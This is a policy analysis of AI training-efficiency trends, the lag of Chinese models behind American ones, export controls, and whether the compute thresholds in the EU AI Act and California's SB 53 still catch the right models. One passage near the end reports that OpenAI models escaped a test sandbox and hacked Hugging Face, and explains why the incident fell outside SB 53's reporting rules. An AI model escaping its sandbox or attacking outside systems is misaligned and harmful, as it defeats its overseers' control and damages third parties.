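| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Benchmarks | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's essay | The author's judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 1 year |
| Scher | Analysis of catch-up | Matching an existing capability | About 60× | 7 months |

The middle rows are the ones to use for predicting the best model that a leading company can build next year, since the lower figures leave out post-training. The last row is for estimating when a company with far fewer chips could match an existing model. It has the least support of any row, and applying it to new capabilities would be a mistake.

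### OpenAI's loss record

The data behind most of these rates end in 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, figures that developers seldom share. The losses are for base models, before any post-training, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8.

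Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of the models for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to loss over time, which meet in February 2026. Before that month loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss dropped by about 0.07 in the three years and three months before the break and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

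Loss falls when a developer trains with more compute as well as when algorithms improve, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that algorithmic efficiency grew seven times as fast. To work out C0 ÷ C1, an analyst would need each model's training compute and the scaling curve for the older methods, and the loss record contains neither.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) attributes the break to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the improvements it had accumulated and, soon after, the larger clusters it had built during those years. On this account, the slow years before 2026 were also abnormal, and part of the acceleration is a return to the earlier path.

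Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports the first half of that story. It finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It also relays doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the scores, and the set of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact. The blog's author doubts this, and a small test set seems unlikely to cause such a large and sustained drop.

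### Progress that loss cannot show

Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good results. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, equal to about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

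Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how fast capability rises at a fixed loss in open-weight reasoning models, a group in which Chinese developers are prominent. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so tracking only loss would miss about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

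The break in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 does not appear in two capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. To explain the difference, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

The indexes also have breaks in trend. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning. An analyst who saw only the best model at each date could mistake these speedups for two accelerations of the whole field.

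Reasoning models also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for training but increase the number it needs to serve customers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but the models generate far more text for each answer.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI in December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling law, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed how little compute most of the company's 2026 models had taken. Kaplan can see training records that outside researchers have to guess at, so this is better evidence than another fit to public data, although it comes from one company and gives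 no yearly rate. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

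## What efficiency does to the link between chips and capability

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most recent gains and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource. These can both be true, because a better training method reduces the number of chips anyone needs to reach a given capability and also lets the developer with the most chips build something better than before.

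### Two developers with the same methods

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that uses 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose one developer has ten times as many chips as another. The larger trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP today, the smaller with 10^25, and both adopt every new method immediately. If neither buys more chips, the smaller developer matches today's frontier once efficiency has risen tenfold:

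years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly efficiency gain)

In practice, developers buy more chips. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that computing resources for AI have grown 4.6-fold a year, and the table uses that rate for cases where training compute grows.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Whose training compute grows | Time until the smaller developer reaches today's frontier | Larger developer's effective compute by then | Ratio between them |
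|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Neither | 2.1 years | 10^27 | 10 |
| 6× | Neither | 1.3 years | 10^27 | 10 |
| 3× | Both | 10.5 months | 10^27 | 10 |
| 6× | Both | 8 months | 10^27 | 10 |
| 3× | Only the larger | 2.1 years | 2.4 × 10^28 | 240 |
| 6× | Only the larger | 1.3 years | 7.1 × 10^27 | 71 |

Faster progress in training efficiency shortens a smaller developer's lag behind a larger one without narrowing the ratio between them. In the first four rows, the lag falls from two years to eight months, while the larger developer keeps exactly a tenfold lead. A shrinking lag in months is therefore weak evidence that a gap in chips is closing.

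### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given budget can buy.

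In a hypothetical example, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can build one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the developers with the most compute and then spread to others.

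Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows both effects. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 after a training run of roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Two years later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 with a sixth of that compute. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150, and an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative puts its training compute at about three times GPT-4's.

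The efficiency that Pilz and colleagues describe is performance per dollar, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Chinese developers benefit less from cheaper chips, because export controls stop them from simply buying more of the best ones.

In this model, the leader stays ahead even if every new method becomes public immediately, provided that the leader gets new methods no later than its followers do and that additional compute keeps producing useful gains. If methods spread slowly, the lead grows.

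### Who gets the new methods

Leading developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals now learn such details mainly when staff change jobs, information leaks or they make the same discovery themselves.

DeepSeek, by contrast, has described nearly all its innovations in detail. American companies can apply them to many more chips, so CSIS thinks the techniques could help American companies more than Chinese ones.

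Publishing a method also doesn't benefit everyone equally, because some methods help only in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests on small language models in which methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods that depend on scale made the smallest models worse and gave no net benefit as the models grew. This fits the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

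So the first condition holds comfortably. What American companies withhold and what DeepSeek publishes both favour the developers with the most chips.

### Whether more compute keeps paying

The second condition is more doubtful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase the big spender's advantage. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Loss follows this scaling law:

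loss = 1,070 × (effective compute)^−0.155 + 1.7

More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, and as both developers approach that floor, their models become harder to tell apart. At the paper's growth rates, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the bigger spender is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the smaller one.

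Three of the same researchers have since qualified that result. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can finish, the gap usually persists. (The boundary is a measure that grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.)

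The same two models can be close on one kind of measure and far apart on the other. By the paper's reasoning, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, which implies that a tenfold advantage results in about 30% fewer errors. Suppose the smaller developer's model fails at 10% of steps and the larger developer's at 7%, and several years of shared progress cut those rates to 1% and 0.7%. The gap on a test of single steps shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, but on a task that requires 100 steps to all succeed, the smaller developer's model now finishes 37% of the time and the larger developer's 50%.

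The right measure depends on what a government is worried about. If it is worried about a fixed capability, such as giving competent instructions for a known attack, followers will reach it, and more compute will not preserve the leader's advantage. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, or between rival armed forces, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues make the same exception for zero-sum competition.

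### Finding better methods takes compute too

A country short of chips might also discover fewer methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how many chips such research needs. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. From the paper behind each one, he added up the FLOP used in the experiments and, separately, the speed of the hardware available to the researchers.

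Training every model for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could repeat this training in about 32 hours at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved for V3. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory across a cluster, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

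Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed rose 2.14-fold. Barnett estimates that capping researchers at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in rival countries.

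The evidence supports a narrower conclusion because Barnett counted only the experiments in papers that introduced successful ideas. This leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether those ideas still help in large models. He also covered only pretraining in open models, and he counted a minor adjustment as much as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, so the compute used in the published experiments is not the minimum needed.

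If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or about 370 H100s running for 90 days. China has far more than enough chips for that. A single company with 20,000 H100-equivalents could run about 50 such projects at once, but only if it stopped training and serving its main models. Chip supply is therefore likely to limit research by restricting how many ideas one company can try at full scale.

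Training methods also spread between countries. Of the 17 innovations Barnett listed for V3, DeepSeek had developed five. Its true share is probably lower, since companies tend to cite their own work. A Chinese developer can use a method that someone else has published without spending the resources needed to discover it.

### How far Chinese models trail

According to Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

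Several newer estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so these estimates are a fair but imperfect guide to how Chinese models compare. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes tests of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to match earlier frontier scores.

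| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in Import AI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
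| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed on task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The lag has probably shortened in 2026, though the rows use different tests and can't be read as one trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure several years of models, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Not everyone expects the lag to keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

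Gaps look much smaller when expressed as percentages. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That same month, CAISI found a lag of about eight months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On tests with a maximum score, percentage gaps shrink as both sides approach that maximum, for the reason Fogelson and colleagues give.

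A single model can also match the frontier on one skill and be well behind on another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

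### What the lag shows about compute

If all developers used the same methods, an analyst could convert a developer's lag behind the leader into a ratio of effective compute by raising the yearly growth in effective compute to the power of the lag in years. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.8-fold. A four-month lag would then imply that the leader had 2.4 times as much effective compute, and an eight-month lag 5.8 times as much. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, the ratios would be 3 and 9.

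Training compute estimates for individual models don't fit this. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which came out two weeks later. The same growth rates imply that Qwen3 should have trailed by nine to twelve months, but it scored 145 only about three months after OpenAI's o3 had passed that score.

xAI's Grok 4, also from July 2025, is an even more striking case. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Qwen3's. Grok 4 scored 147, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

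These comparisons show that we can't infer how many chips a developer has from its model's score. Amazon owns an enormous fleet of chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparisons don't show that compute is unimportant, because xAI may have used its compute poorly and some of the estimates could be badly wrong.

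A lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that the length they could handle doubled every 5.5 months, which gives the lag of 4.4 months. If it had doubled every 3.9 months, the same gap in ability would equal a lag of 3.1 months. These figures compare released models, so they leave out any that companies keep private. They also don't measure how many customers a company can serve.

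### Distillation

Distillation could explain part of the difference between the lag expected from China's compute and the lag testers observe, because estimates of a developer's training compute leave out the compute used to train the stronger model it distilled from.

OpenAI told *The New York Times* in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had inappropriately distilled its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong because DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. That is suggestive, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many web pages that quote ChatGPT. CSIS also notes that more advanced kinds of distillation require access to the stronger model's internals, which outsiders don't have.

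In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder, which sees Kimi K3's poor hacking results as consistent with the charge. One possible explanation is that the public versions of American models have safeguards meant to refuse hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would collect plenty of good front-end code but few working exploits. K3 is strong at front-end code and weak at exploits. But it could show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put little effort into hacking skills, so the results do not establish whether the company distilled.

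If distillation has contributed a lot, the crackdown that Ahmed describes should lengthen the lag as new models come out. If the lag stays at three or four months, better methods were probably the main reason it was so short.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes Chinese AI capability depend less on Chinese chips and more on American models. A developer can come close to the stronger model through distillation, but needs its own compute or ideas to surpass it. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because a developer can get the outputs through an account with an online service.

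### The dispute over export controls

DeepSeek's success gave critics two arguments against the controls. One is that the controls failed, since a Chinese company built an excellent model anyway. The other is that they backfired. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, argued that limits on advanced chips had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation in efficiency.

The first argument is strongest against the October 2022 rule, which left the H800 on sale. Former officials told CSIS that the US government knew by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but the government did not close the gap until ten months later. V3 is therefore evidence that this limit was badly drawn, but it provides little evidence about limits that keep out chips as fast as the H800.

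CSIS offers several replies to the claim that export controls spurred efficiency. Every leading developer was already trying to use less compute, because that saves money with or without controls. A fair test would compare what DeepSeek did with what it could have done with more chips, which nobody can observe. Nvidia was also selling every chip it could get made, so each chip sent to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, usually in the United States.

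Zhang may still be right about the direction of DeepSeek's research. Its work on slow links between chips makes most sense for a company that has to use them. But because DeepSeek published the results, better-equipped rivals could use many of them too.

Supporters of the controls argue that a chip shortage makes it harder to run experiments, serve customers and move to larger models, and that a cheap final training run doesn't reveal these problems. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In 2026 he gave investors much the same explanation for why DeepSeek could not train larger models. Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said after R1's release that DeepSeek's success did not disprove the key role of computing power.

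Such statements can't be taken entirely at face value. Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which CSIS attributes to their use of the H800. V3's respectable utilisation five months later suggests that a skilled team could avoid most of that extra computation.

Chinese companies' behavior is better evidence. They have paid for smuggled chips and rented large numbers abroad, which would make little sense if efficient methods had made chips plentiful. Epoch AI found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve customers with Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek suspended new registrations when users rushed to it in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it had run out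 of capacity.

American companies also responded to DeepSeek as the performance effect predicts. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon then planned to spend nearly 50% more on chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic's Amodei argued that companies put all their savings from efficiency into training smarter models.

Supporters of the controls have the better case on scale, but critics are right that controls cannot keep a fixed capability out of reach for long. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the "meek models" research, warns that restricting compute may not be enough once modest budgets can buy frontier abilities. On current general tests, a Chinese developer can match most of a leading American developer's capabilities within three to eight months. Nobody knows how much shorter that lag would be without the controls, so a government that relies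 on them should plan for a delay of months.

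## Testing whether a compute threshold still catches the right models

Unlike export controls, which apply to chips, compute thresholds apply to models. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold can stop covering the models that legislators meant to regulate.

### The figures in law

| Law | Figure | What counts towards it | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All computation that improves the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The Commission, by delegated act |
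| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | A transparency report for each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York and Illinois laws | Frameworks similar to SB 53; New York's 2025 bill used 10^26 | In New York's 2025 bill, training compute, with a separate rule for distilled models | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | The state legislatures |

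The EU can make exceptions to its 10^25 compute threshold in both directions. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

California uses the figure to define companies as well as models. Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26, or started to, is a "frontier developer", according to National Law Review. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on these definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

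*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of all three states' laws. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

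### How fast a fixed figure goes out of date

Suppose that reaching some capability took T0 operations in year 0, and that training becomes g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability takes:

matching figure = T0 ÷ g^t

For a threshold of 10^26 after three years, a threefold yearly gain gives:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A sixfold gain, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, gives:

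10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

A model trained with more compute than the matching figure but less than the legal threshold counts as a miss, because it has the capability the threshold was meant to catch but isn't subject to the legal duties. If training efficiency triples each year, the misses after three years include every competently trained model between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
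|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

The answer also depends on the starting date. The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. If we count from the order, the three-year column roughly describes late 2026. But California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and a legislator could say that the figure was chosen for the models of that time. If we count from then, the matching figure in December 2026 is about 2.7 × 10^25 at a threefold gain and 1.2 × 10^25 at a sixfold gain.

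A harder problem is that nobody specified which capability the 10^26 FLOP threshold was meant to catch. GPT-4, the leading model in October 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was a guess about models that did not yet exist. The formula shows how far out of date such a figure is, but not whether it was right when it was set.

Comparing GPT-4 with the updated DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on the rate of drift. V3 came two years later and beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixth of the compute. This implies that training efficiency rose at least 2.4-fold a year (the square root of six), and probably more, since V3 scored well above GPT-4.

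### DeepSeek-V3 and later models against the laws

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, so neither catches it. It would also have fallen far below the 10^26 threshold in New York's 2025 bill and any Illinois threshold set at California's level. R1's extra training would bring the total to only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Whether V3 counts as a miss depends on the law. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a year before V3's release. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute equivalent to 10^25 had fallen to 3.3 × 10^24 by the time V3 came out, which is exactly V3's total. If it improved sixfold, the equivalent had fallen to 1.7 × 10^24, well below V3's total. Models of the kind it was meant to cover were therefore already falling below the EU's threshold. V3 was not a miss for California's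 threshold, because even with a sixfold annual gain counted from October 2023, 10^26 was still equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^25 when V3 appeared, which is more than V3 used.

Among later models, total training compute is only loosely related to capability. The capability scores below come from Epoch AI's index. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are estimates that Epoch AI labels speculative, and Cunningham reconstructed those for LongCat 2.0 and Kimi K3.

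| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | EU figure, 10^25 | California's figure, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 update, March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 | Below | Below |
| Qwen3 reasoning model, July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 | Below | Below |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Above | Above |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | About 6 × 10^25 | 150 | Above | Below |
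| LongCat 2.0, 2026 | About 10^25 | – | On the line | Below |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | – | Above | Below |

The EU's threshold catches GPT-4, which has the lowest score of the five scored models, but misses two that scored higher. California's threshold catches Grok 4 but misses GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4. GPT-5 would exceed California's threshold if its true compute were about 70% above the estimate.

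### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of that table rests on outsiders' estimates, but in December 2026 Kaplan and another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement, reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had taken far less compute than the threshold. The totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong, so these models stayed below 10^26 FLOP even with the later stages of training counted.

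Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. SB 53 may therefore still cover Anthropic's most capable models. One model above 10^26 is also enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, with company-wide duties.

If a model falls below the compute threshold, its developer is exempt only from the SB 53 duties that apply to individual models. A Claude model below the threshold needs no transparency report, even if it was among the best in the world when it was released. Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

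The disclosure also shows that outsiders can misjudge which side of a threshold a model is on. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold, and now thinks that several of them were below the threshold. A regulator relying on public estimates would have made the same mistake.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold since June, and that McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The claim flatters Anthropic, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation probably wouldn't have made it.

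In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident fell outside SB 53 because of the law's definition of a reportable incident, not its compute threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state official told a hearing the hack "did not meet the threshold", meaning the threshold for reporting an incident. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute figure. The models may also have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though developers usually keep such totals secret, but the reporting rule would not have covered the incident either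 way.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. backslashN worries about plans that would let developers publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. A run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,400 over the same period, which would draw roughly 3 megawatts including cooling and other equipment and would be much easier to hide.

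Vladimir_Nesov answered that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but if they are right, an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could only just stop someone from secretly reproducing Fable 5.0. After another year of similar progress, the compute needed would be well below the threshold.

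### Catching models that are no longer near the frontier

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As developers spend more, training runs above the threshold become common, and the law starts to cover models that nobody considers advanced.

Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost:

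37,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $160 million

That is about 0.4% of what Anthropic now spends in a year. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million, which many companies that are not at the frontier can afford.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would be covered by a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 by a threshold of 10^26. They also expected the number of new models crossing each threshold to grow every year. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators who use a training compute threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. It warned that its projections are probably undercounts, because models well behind the frontier attract less notice and their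 developers publish less about them.

Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 than these forecasts suggest. The forecasts assume that growing budgets produce larger training runs. Anthropic's budget grew enormously, yet most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26, so most of the money must have gone elsewhere, such as to experiments and serving customers. This affects the 10^25 forecast less, because a training run can use several times 10^25 and still be well under 10^26.

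Both errors can affect the same model. Suppose the largest training run in year 0 takes 10^26 FLOP, that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. In year 3, someone trains a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP. Measured in year-0 terms, its effective compute is:

10^26 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^27

So this model is considerably more capable than anything the law was written for, but the largest run of year 3 uses the same methods and 64 times as much compute, 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who fears a particular capability should worry about the smaller model and others trained with much less compute, while one who wants to watch the most advanced developers can ignore it.

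The threshold therefore has to fall as training methods improve if the aim is to keep catching a fixed capability, but rise as training runs grow if the aim is to catch only frontier models. Neither the EU nor California has clearly chosen one aim. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve, but it also requires the Commission to take algorithmic improvements into account when it amends the threshold. California's SB 53 refers to "frontier" models, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and a model is no less able to cause one after a competitor builds a better model. A California State Assembly analysis describes these catastrophes as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

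Covering a model needlessly usually does less harm than missing one that matters. A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and California's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. A regulator that misses a model may learn nothing about it until something goes wrong. But an office with a few dozen technical staff would struggle to examine 300 models properly, and the dangerous ones could get less attention as a result.

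### What training totals leave out

Even a figure that someone adjusted every year would measure only what went into the model before release. Users can get more out of a finished model by spending more compute when they run it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and it is easy to check whether an answer works, as it is with many hacking tasks. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is:

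1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. If each of the 20 attempts produced 10,000 tokens, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP for all of them, roughly a two-hundred-millionth of its training compute. No training threshold could register the difference between 10% and 88%. (Real attempts are not fully independent, so the improvement would usually be smaller.)

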